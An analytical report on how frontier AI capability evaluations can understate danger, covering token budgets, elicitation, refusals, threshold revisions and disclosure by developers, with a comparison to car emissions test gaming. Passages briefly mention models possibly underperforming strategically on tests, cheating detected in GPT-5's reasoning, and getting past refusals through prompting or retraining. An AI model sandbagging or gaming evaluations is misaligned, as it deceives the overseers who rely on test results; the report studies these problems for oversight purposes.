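Models read and write text in fragments called *tokens*, and testers usually limit a model's effort by capping the number it may use. Until late 2025 such caps made little difference to hacking tests, because most models got stuck long before reaching them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with the company Irregular, reports that larger budgets help models released since then more. These models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a rise that it says "could cross capability thresholds".

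A cap on tokens affects the longest tasks first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 4 hours. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model could finish AISI's simulated attack on a network, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

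Elsewhere the effect ranges from large to negligible. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget for FrontierMath from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million, and scores rose by about 12 points on average, though this figure is rough because it comes from only twelve problems. Raising the budget for Humanity's Last Exam from 64,000 tokens to 5 million also added about 12 points. Nearly doubling the already generous budget for SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, added 0.3 points. Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code likewise hardly changed when METR quadrupled the budget to 32 million tokens.

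Readers of a test report can check whether a cap was too tight if the developer publishes scores at several budgets. McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast the score $y$ is still rising when the budget runs out:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

McFadyen and colleagues measure a model's rate of improvement, $g$, in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and treat anything under 1 as nearly flat. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million has a $g$ of about 10. If that trend continued, it would score roughly 53% with 500 million tokens and cross a 50% threshold. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving by more than 1 point per tenfold increase at 50 million tokens. The scores are therefore lower bounds on what the models can do, even though the budget was far above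 the usual one.

### Further training

Someone who has a copy of a model can also train it further. Wei and colleagues tested what an attacker could achieve with a small open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and eight hours on a single high-end chip. The attacker had no outside help or stronger model to learn from. The researchers had the model attempt practice puzzles, then trained it on its successful attempts. They also tried more attempts, longer runs, prompts that the model rewrote after each failure, and redesigned agent software.

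Within that budget, performance on hacking puzzles from a high-school competition improved by more than 40% relative to the baseline. Training was only one of the five methods, so the figure measures how much a small budget can improve performance, rather than the effect of training alone. Even so, a developer that tests a model only as it stands and then releases it for anyone to download has tested something weaker than what a modestly equipped attacker would use.

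Training also has limits as an elicitation method. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers cannot train a model to reveal an ability they have no examples of, such as finding a type of security flaw that no human has discovered.

### Models that refuse

If a hazard test counts refusals as failed tasks, a model trained to refuse will score low even though it still has the knowledge. Filters that block the request or the answer have the same effect. People can get past both safeguards by wording prompts cleverly, retraining the model, or stealing a version that lacks them.

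FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured the gap indirectly in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, using models from 2024. Its researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they asked chemistry questions that were related to weapons but harmless enough not to set off the filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% of the questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. If o1 knew as much about the requests it refused as about the others, a test that counted refusals as failures would have given it about 11% at most. o1 would look about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro if judged only by its refusals, although Gemini got only 45% of the chemistry questions right.

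Testing only the finished product also makes a threshold circular, because the safeguards lower the score that is supposed to determine whether the model needs them. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose that developers test both a version that does not refuse and the version with safeguards, and disclose both results at least to approved government bodies. They draw a different conclusion from each combination of results.

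| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to offer online or for download |
| No dangerous ability | Often complies | May be safe now, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | May be safe online with restrictions, but not for download |
| Dangerous ability | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

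Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025 and found that developers rarely gave both results, although OpenAI had done so for o1. Some descriptions were also vague. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions without saying how often they refused, and models that Meta tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests.

Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, so a version without safeguards may not exist until someone makes it. Making it well takes work, and if a developer does it badly, refusals or clumsy retraining will lower the score it reports.

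### Deciding when the score is uncertain

A rule also has to specify what happens when the evidence is compatible with both sides of the line. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model passes 22 of 50 tasks. Its score is 44%, and the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

$$0.44 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{50}}$$

or about 30% to 58%. If the rule uses the estimate, the model escapes the obligations. If the rule uses the upper end of the interval, the obligations apply.

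Intervals for real models can be wider still. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A hypothetical threshold of five hours would be above both estimates but inside both intervals.

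The choice of rule changes the developer's incentives. With 50 tasks, a model whose true success rate is 52% has about a 34% chance of scoring below the threshold. Under a rule based on the upper bound, it would have to pass no more than 18 tasks to avoid the obligations, which has about a 2% chance of happening. That rule also causes more false alarms, since a model with a true rate of 40% would face the obligations about two-thirds of the time.

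Developers can reduce that risk by running a larger test. If the score stayed at 44%, about 263 tasks would bring the upper bound under 50%. Using the upper bound therefore gives developers a reason to measure the score more precisely, instead of letting them benefit from a small, noisy test as using the estimate would.

But the interval covers only chance variation under one fixed way of testing. It doesn't account for better agent software or a larger budget, so a developer that allows too few tokens on 1,000 tasks will get a precise underestimate. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no test can establish an upper bound on a model's *ability*, because testers have no principled way to know that they have drawn all of it out. A sensible rule would combine the statistical upper bound with evidence that more effort had stopped raising the score. Even then, the score may have stopped rising because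 of the agent software's limits rather than the model's.

### Low effort or a low score on purpose?

Low testing effort is weak evidence of a motive to keep scores low, because organisations that gain nothing from low scores also fail to draw out models' full abilities. AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens and simple agent software for one of its measures so that it could compare models over time, though it knew this "artificially lowers success rates". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may lead METR to measure some models late or skip them. METR has also had to correct scoring software that rejected right answers because of stray spaces. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models returned empty or cut-off answers, and reports that the developer MiniMax saw a 23-point difference on one test depending on how testers connected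 to its model.

Cost, deadlines and ignorance of better methods can all be innocent explanations for limited testing, but how convincing they are depends on the circumstances. Cost is a poor excuse for a leading developer running automated hacking tests. AISI paid about $10 for an average run at 50 million tokens and less than $60 for the most expensive. The hacking suite that McFadyen and colleagues analysed has 71 tasks with five runs each, which would come to roughly $3,550 per model at the average price. Staff time adds to that, and experiments with human volunteers cost far more. A deadline is easier to believe as the reason if the developer later repeats the test properly and publishes the result. Ignorance of a method is plausible because AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and nobody who tested GPT-4 Turbo before Naptime existed could have used its software. It is not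 a valid excuse if the developer was already using the method elsewhere.

The most informative comparison is probably between tests run by the same company. Suppose a developer gives its model ten attempts and 50 million tokens on the coding tests it advertises, but one attempt and 2 million tokens on a hacking test that could trigger obligations. Neither a general desire to save compute nor ignorance of how effort affects scores would explain the difference. The developer might still have wanted to keep the hacking test comparable with earlier ones, so the investigator should check whether it fixed the settings before seeing any results. Reducing the attempts or tokens after a trial run scored near the threshold would be much more incriminating.

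Repeating the tests with more effort would provide another kind of evidence about whether a developer lowered scores deliberately. Habit and software faults should lower scores on many tests, including those with no threshold nearby, whereas a strategic developer has reason to lower only scores near a threshold. A repeat test cannot establish intent on its own, partly because models may underperform in tests even when the developer doesn't want them to.

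Outside evaluators sometimes lack what they need for such comparisons. METR disclosed that it based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

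## What do AI developers choose to test and disclose near their thresholds?

Before a developer sets the number of attempts and the budget for a test, it chooses which tasks will represent a threshold and which version of the model will attempt them. Later it decides which results to publish. The developer also wrote the threshold and can change it. Companies and outside reviewers have documented examples of each choice, but they rarely establish why the company made it.

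### The tasks that stand for a threshold

Because it would be unsafe to let people build a biological weapon as a test, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, by having people plan how to acquire one, some with the model's help and some without. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, people without the model scored 25%, and the model multiplied that score by 2.53, to about 63%. Anthropic had set its threshold at a fivefold improvement.

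A fivefold improvement on 25% would be 125%, so no model could have crossed the threshold if scores stopped at 100%. The scale presumably went higher. Forecasting AI Futures, following Epoch AI, adds that it is unclear where the fivefold figure came from or how skilled the participants were. Their skill matters a great deal because the measure is a ratio. If less experienced people had scored 12% alone and the model had still brought them to 63%, the improvement would have been more than fivefold.

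AI research is even harder to represent with a test. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and their framing flawed. METR had found in earlier research that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

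How much such a miscount matters depends on what the missing person would have said. Suppose 15 of the 16 people in a survey say that a model cannot replace a junior colleague, and one does not reply. Counting the missing reply as a "no" gives 0 "yes" answers out of 16, and the 95% upper limit on the share of all staff who would say "yes" is 17%. Leaving the reply out raises the limit to 18%. If the missing person would have said "yes", the limit rises to 26%. The small sample is a bigger weakness than the miscount, because even if all 16 people said "no", about one in six of all staff could still disagree.

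METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests since the release of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of any public report in that time that the model had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic planned to amend the public version, so METR also wrote an updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but it recommends that readers use the original.

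By August, Anthropic had a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

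Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which makes the test better at separating strong models but also lowers their scores. Suppose Anthropic had started with 100 problems and removed 40. A model that could solve those 40 and 62.8% of the other 60 would have scored 78% on the full set. The 85% threshold therefore applies only to one selection of problems, and Anthropic would have to recalibrate it if the selection changed.

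Model 2 looks less remarkable on a broader measure. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. He suspects this figure is too low because Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and may not have given it a wide range of skills. Anthropic published both results. If a developer had published only the index result, the same model would have looked much less impressive.

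OpenAI also built a test from 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed one of its major projects by at least a day. GPT-5 solved about 2% of them, according to OpenAI's August 2025 technical document for the model. Outsiders cannot rerun this kind of test. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, a public set of research engineering tasks created by METR. Others can repeat that test, but models may encounter public tasks in training.

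xAI, the developer of the Grok models, came closer than these companies to a score threshold in the strict sense. In its August 2025 risk management framework, it required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. xAI reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4 and, that November, 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. The second result is just inside the limit, but two results can't establish bunching. The limit is also so loose that a model could meet it while lying in almost half of the test cases.

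A developer can also replace tasks that it has already named. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had used different autonomy tests from the placeholder tasks in its policy, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first. It considered the new tests a better measure of the same benchmark, work that takes an expert two to eight hours. They may well be, but a company that can swap tests after seeing some results could keep the ones its models fail. A dated record of when it chose each test would help rule this out.

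### The version of the model

Training produces a series of saved versions, or *checkpoints*, and developers often begin safety tests before the final one exists. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model, compared with months for GPT-4. Former employees told the newspaper that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints instead of the models it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the final versions.

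Two versions of a model with the same name can differ considerably. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of over 25% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the version released the following April and measured about 10%. The change in version may not explain the whole gap, because OpenAI may have used more computing power and the set of questions had changed. However, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on a different benchmark, said that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use. A test for dangerous abilities on the earlier version might therefore have overstated what the released one could do. More often, further training increases a model's ability, so an early test understates it.

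Outside testers have limited means of checking what developers give them. Before the release of GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to fill out an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the measured abilities were not misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. The review also detected many cases of cheating. If a developer answers the checklist falsely, someone could later expose it, but the answers still come from the developer.

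Some frameworks have set a testing schedule instead of requiring a test of every checkpoint. In May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in method, and after every three months of further training. That October, Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation.

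A model may cross a threshold between two scheduled tests, so Anthropic's policy had called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not confidently predict abilities that far ahead, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale.

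The choice of checkpoint now matters before any public release, because developers use strong models in their own research. Anthropic reviews a model before giving its staff wide access. Mowshowitz reports that this review is short, mostly involves discussion among the people responsible, and takes most or all of its evidence from older checkpoints. He dislikes the reliance on older checkpoints but sees no easy way to avoid it. For Model 2, Anthropic began with a limited deployment in areas with better controls. It has no plan to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A rule that required tests only before public release would therefore not have covered Model 2.

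Developers sometimes test versions that are more dangerous than the one they intend to offer. Before releasing its gpt-oss models for download in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. OpenAI reported that even this version did not reach its "High" level. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic separately assessed the alignment of a variant of Opus 4.6 that refused fewer requests.

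### Late and missing model cards

Developers usually publish their test results in a *system card* or *model card*, a technical document that accompanies a release. In 2025, several of these documents came out late, and one never appeared.

| Product | Developer | Release | Card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | OpenAI | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
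| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April | None | – |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

OpenAI first offered deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. It published the tool's system card when it widened access. Google called the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although the public could soon use it for free. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a transparency commitment made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests.

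OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model. Labels such as "frontier" and "experimental" can determine whether a company reports anything, and the company usually decides when to apply them. OpenAI's explanation may still be sound, since GPT-4.1 was not a reasoning model and the company already offered more capable models.

Some of the delayed documents contained concerning findings. In the deep research card, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert level for hacking ability. Late publication does not imply an embarrassing result, but the delays meant that people used the products for weeks before outsiders could examine the evidence about their safety.

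Some disclosures go beyond what a card normally contains. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it can oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to have independent evaluators monitor these measures from inside the company. Anthropic chose the measures itself, so they may not cover what would worry outsiders most. Publishing them regularly would still make it harder to drop an inconvenient figure unnoticed.

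### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering events up to 15 July, Anthropic had to state how much AI was speeding up its research. Its threshold was a doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic reported that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts METR's description of how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Zinner reports the same number and says METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR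 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was true if the factor was 1.97. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, a gap much smaller than any plausible error in the estimate, and readers of the public version did not learn that Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible. This documented difference in emphasis between the private and public accounts doesn't establish that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The company believed the true figure was probably lower than its central estimate, and it gave METR the document that made the comparison possible.

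METR called it plausible, without claiming it was probable, that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

METR's broader assessment, released the same day, covered the period up to October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In METR's main analysis, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects error in each model's score but not the choice of models. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about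 the spread of task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well. A slow period before late 2025 may also have made the later increase look larger.

AP (2026) reported the main finding and a response from Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

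METR then had to separate AI's contribution from other causes. It ruled out faster growth in training compute and judged that, by October, AI probably accounted for about 80% of the increase. It described that percentage as subjective. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, AI would have added 0.8, and Anthropic would have reached a rate of 1.2 without it. The acceleration relative to a world without AI assistance would then be

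$$\frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.67$$

On these figures, Anthropic has doubled its earlier rate but not the rate it would have reached without AI. Its policy refers to both comparisons, so whether it has crossed the threshold may depend on which one a reader emphasises. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, compared the new rate with the earlier one and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

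### Rewriting the line

Anthropic's August report listed updates to two thresholds since February, but the company had begun making them months earlier. On 2 April it clarified the threshold for AI research. The February policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which could mean doubling either progress in overall AI abilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it meant overall abilities and that the clarification did not significantly change the policy.

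A threshold can be much easier to cross if it is read as measuring productivity rather than overall progress, because a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for a training run. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though METR treated this as very loose evidence.

The baseline also changed. The February wording used the years 2018–2024, while the July policy uses the fastest sustained progress before AI made a significant contribution. If progress in that fastest period exceeded the 2018–2024 average, the new threshold is higher.

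The second update, on 26 May, changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The earlier threshold applied to models that could significantly help people develop them. The new one applies to models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to such work, according to the wording quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that records changes in company policies. Anthropic said the change would make the threshold follow the threat more closely.

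A model that could make an expert team much faster without being able to replace an expert would meet the old description but not the new one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give significant help with such weapons but do not meet the revised threshold. Mowshowitz accepts a shortage of experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries that the new definition ignores other routes. The revision evidently affects how Anthropic classifies its models, but this does not establish that Anthropic made it for that reason, and the stated reason is at least coherent.

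Developers can also reduce the obligations that come with crossing a threshold, without affecting any test score. Anthropic's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, included protection against theft of the model. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers this protection had to stop. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Eight days after the change, which it called minor, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

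In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities to which it assigns risk levels. It had rated GPT-4o and o1 "medium" for persuasion, one level below the point at which it would have withheld a model. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other policies, such as its rules for users. It also reserved the right to relax its own safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a similar risk, in September 2025.

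Mowshowitz argues that companies must be able to loosen their rules sometimes, because otherwise they would never adopt strict ones. But he wants changes to be much harder to justify when a model is about to cross a threshold, even if keeping the old rule then seems foolish and means giving something up. Without that restraint, a commitment made in advance adds little to the judgement the company would have made anyway. He expects leading developers to find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way, and to act on an obvious danger that their definitions don't cover.

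### Ratings of the frameworks

A vague framework leaves more room for all of these choices. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria are based on risk management principles from safety-critical industries and cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

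The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost all the frameworks lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, capability thresholds at which development would pause, and a systematic search for unknown risks. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had published ratings in July 2025 that gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

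These scores rate companies' documents, which may be better or worse than their conduct. They also depend on which criteria the researchers considered important, and several companies have since rewritten their policies. The ratings are most useful for identifying what the frameworks lack. For example, if a framework has no numerical risk limit, outsiders have little basis for objecting when the developer calls its risk acceptable.

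### Declaring a threshold early

Developers have also accepted obligations that their test results did not clearly require. Claude Opus 4 fell well short of Anthropic's fivefold threshold, but the company said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards and applied them as a precaution. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software, as having "High" ability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met its definition of that level, which was being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

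Google DeepMind similarly reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This level comes before the threshold itself, so the disclosure was weaker than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Still, a developer trying to keep its scores low would have been unlikely to volunteer it.

These cases count against the idea that developers always use uncertainty to avoid a threshold, but they are weaker evidence of what developers would do if crossing were very expensive. By October 2024, Anthropic was already building the filters, user checks and security measures that ASL-3 would require. A company that has already paid for its safeguards saves much less by staying below the threshold. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to cancel a release, and both could present the decision as evidence of responsibility.

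A declaration also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards work as described. The Next Web reports that Anthropic left its biological weapons filters off for some contractor traffic, totaling 133 million chats, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August 2026 report.

Anthropic moved in stages towards declaring, in November 2026, that it had met the threshold for AI research. On 26 October, in the first version of its share prospectus, it said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and warned that it might recognise an acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it added that it had already recognised an acceleration late once, and by then it was also saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

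Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing does not identify the future models behind the determination, or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when. Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore have little more evidence for checking this declaration than they would have had for checking a denial.

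## How did vehicle makers pass emissions and fuel tests?

Outsiders can check a car maker's figures more easily than an AI developer's, because they can rent the car and measure its emissions on the road. Their measurements show how far official results diverged from those in real driving, and which changes to the tests narrowed the difference.

### A published driving cycle

Until 2017, European makers took their official emissions and fuel figures from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle, or NEDC. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes how it worked. The maker supplied a car and paid an outside company to test it. Testers let the car coast down from speed to measure its resistance to motion. They also put it on a chassis dynamometer, a set of treadmill-like rollers, where a professional driver followed one prescribed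 series of speeds and accelerations that simulated city driving and another that simulated faster roads. Equipment at the tailpipe collected the exhaust, and its carbon content showed how much fuel the engine had burned.

The same test produced the fuel figure on the buyer's label, the carbon dioxide (CO2) figure for regulators, and the results for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs and help form smog. CO2 emissions rise with fuel use, but NOx emissions depend more on how hot the fuel burns and how well the car treats its exhaust. Reducing NOx can increase fuel use.

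Every car has to follow the same test cycle, or the results would reflect the driver and the weather as much as the car. But because the cycle is fixed, engineers know how fast the car will be going at every second, and they can tune the engine for those speeds and neglect the rest. A more drastic approach is to program the engine's computer to detect a test and change the settings. It can do this because, on rollers, the wheels turn while the steering wheel hardly moves, and the speed follows a known pattern.

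### Stripped test cars and illegal software

European rules did not expressly forbid makers from modifying the test car. According to Reynaert and Sallee, makers removed optional equipment to save weight, taped over bodywork seams, took off side mirrors and roof racks, and over-inflated the tyres. They could also choose technologies that did particularly well on the test cycle. The BVRLA, a British vehicle rental association, reports in *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* that the declared CO2 figure was typically about 4% below even the measured one.

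Taping the seams of a test car doesn't make the cars that customers buy more efficient, so it was gaming even where it was legal. Real fuel savings, by contrast, helped makers clear the fuel-economy thresholds in the US Gas Guzzler Tax. American rules left less room for tricks like taping because they specified the test car and the procedure in much more detail.

A *defeat device* is equipment or software that weakens a vehicle's emission controls outside the test. US law forbids makers from selling a vehicle or engine with a device designed for that purpose. It is less clear whether the ban covers an engine tuned to run cleanly on the test cycle and to save fuel elsewhere, and engine makers later disputed where the boundary lay.

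### Official and actual fuel use in the Netherlands

Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's fuel rating. That year the EU announced a limit on the average CO2 emissions of each maker's new cars. It passed the law in 2009 and phased it in from 2012 to 2015, while several countries tied their car taxes to the same ratings. Makers that left their fleets unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

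To see what happened to the ratings, Reynaert and Sallee used records from a Dutch company whose fuel cards employers give to staff with company cars. At each fill-up, the system recorded the litres bought and the driver typed in the odometer reading. After removing unreliable entries, the researchers had 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers. They calculated

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{road fuel use} - \text{official fuel use}}{\text{official fuel use}}$$

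A car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres that actually uses 6 has a gap of 50%.

For models released between 1998 and 2006, the average gap between tested and on-road fuel consumption stayed between 12% and 20%, possibly just because the test cycle had never resembled Dutch driving. The gap then grew to almost 55% for 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the policy began was false.

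A rough calculation from their averages gives a similar answer. After 2008, road fuel use fell from 6.5 to 5.9 litres per 100 kilometres. If road use exceeded the official figure by about 20% at the start and 55% at the end, the official figure fell from 5.4 to 3.8 litres. Road use therefore fell by 0.6 litres while the official figure fell by 1.6, so about 63% of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

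Drivers of company cars often don't pay for their fuel and may drive less economically than other people. That could explain a large gap between tested and actual fuel use, but not a growing one unless their habits changed over the same years. The gap still grew after Reynaert and Sallee allowed for the month of driving, the model, the fuel type and the distance each person drove. They also reasoned that if people drive more carelessly when fuel costs them less, the gap should have grown faster among diesels, which are more efficient, but it did not.

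The gap between test results and real-world driving grew for all ten brands with the most data, while the variation in that gap between models hardly changed. Makers had a reason to game the test for every model because the EU limit applied to their fleet average, and a trick that works on one test car usually works on others.

One weakness of the study is that it had no exempt cars for comparison, unlike Sallee and Slemrod's study of the Gas Guzzler Tax, because the law put similar pressure on all makers at once. Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence suggestive but could not think of a plausible alternative explanation. German drivers' own reports follow the same pattern at a lower level. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) puts the gap at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016.

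### How buyers could gain from a false rating

A false rating can lead people to buy the wrong car, or to buy one when they otherwise wouldn't have. But gaming the test also saves the maker the cost of real compliance, and competition leads makers to pass some of that saving on to buyers through lower prices.

Reynaert and Sallee simulated how gaming affected buyers in the Dutch car market of 2007, under a rule that required each maker to cut its average emissions by 5%. They compared makers that complied honestly, by changing prices to sell more of their efficient models, with makers that met the whole 5% by gaming their ratings. Even if the false ratings completely fooled buyers, gaming left them €215 per household better off than honest compliance did, because they gained €232 from lower prices and lost €17 from poor choices. Without any regulation, the same gaming cost buyers €24, partly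 because makers could charge more for cars that looked efficient.

These sums leave out the damage from pollution. Average fuel consumption was about 6% higher than if makers had complied honestly, and they sold more cars. The benefit to buyers also depends on the regulation being expensive for them. In a version where fuel-saving technology cost less than the fuel it saved, gaming left buyers €375 per household worse off.

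The result suggests that regulators can't rely on customers to object to gaming. An AI developer's customers might also gain from a model that stays below a threshold, if they get it sooner or with fewer restrictions.

Rival makers may not object to gaming either. In the simulation, a maker that gamed alone raised its profits by 38% with the regulation and 20% without it. A maker lost 16% if it stayed honest while all the others gamed. Reynaert and Sallee also suspect that makers felt safer because their competitors were gaming too, since a regulator can hardly order most new cars off the market.

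### The 1998 settlements with truck engine makers

In October 1998, seven makers of heavy-duty diesel engines, with 95% of the US market, settled US government charges that they had fitted defeat devices to about 1.3 million engines. The Department of Justice alleged in *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) that the engines met the NOx limit during the 20-minute official test, but that on the highway their software changed the settings and emissions reached up to three times the limit.

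The official test simulated urban, stop-and-go driving, but long-distance trucks spend much of their time at steady high speed. Engine software could therefore switch to a fuel-saving mode in conditions the test barely covered (Truckinginfo, *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines*). The government estimated that the engines emitted 1.3 million tons of excess NOx in 1998 alone, about 6% of the total from vehicles and industry.

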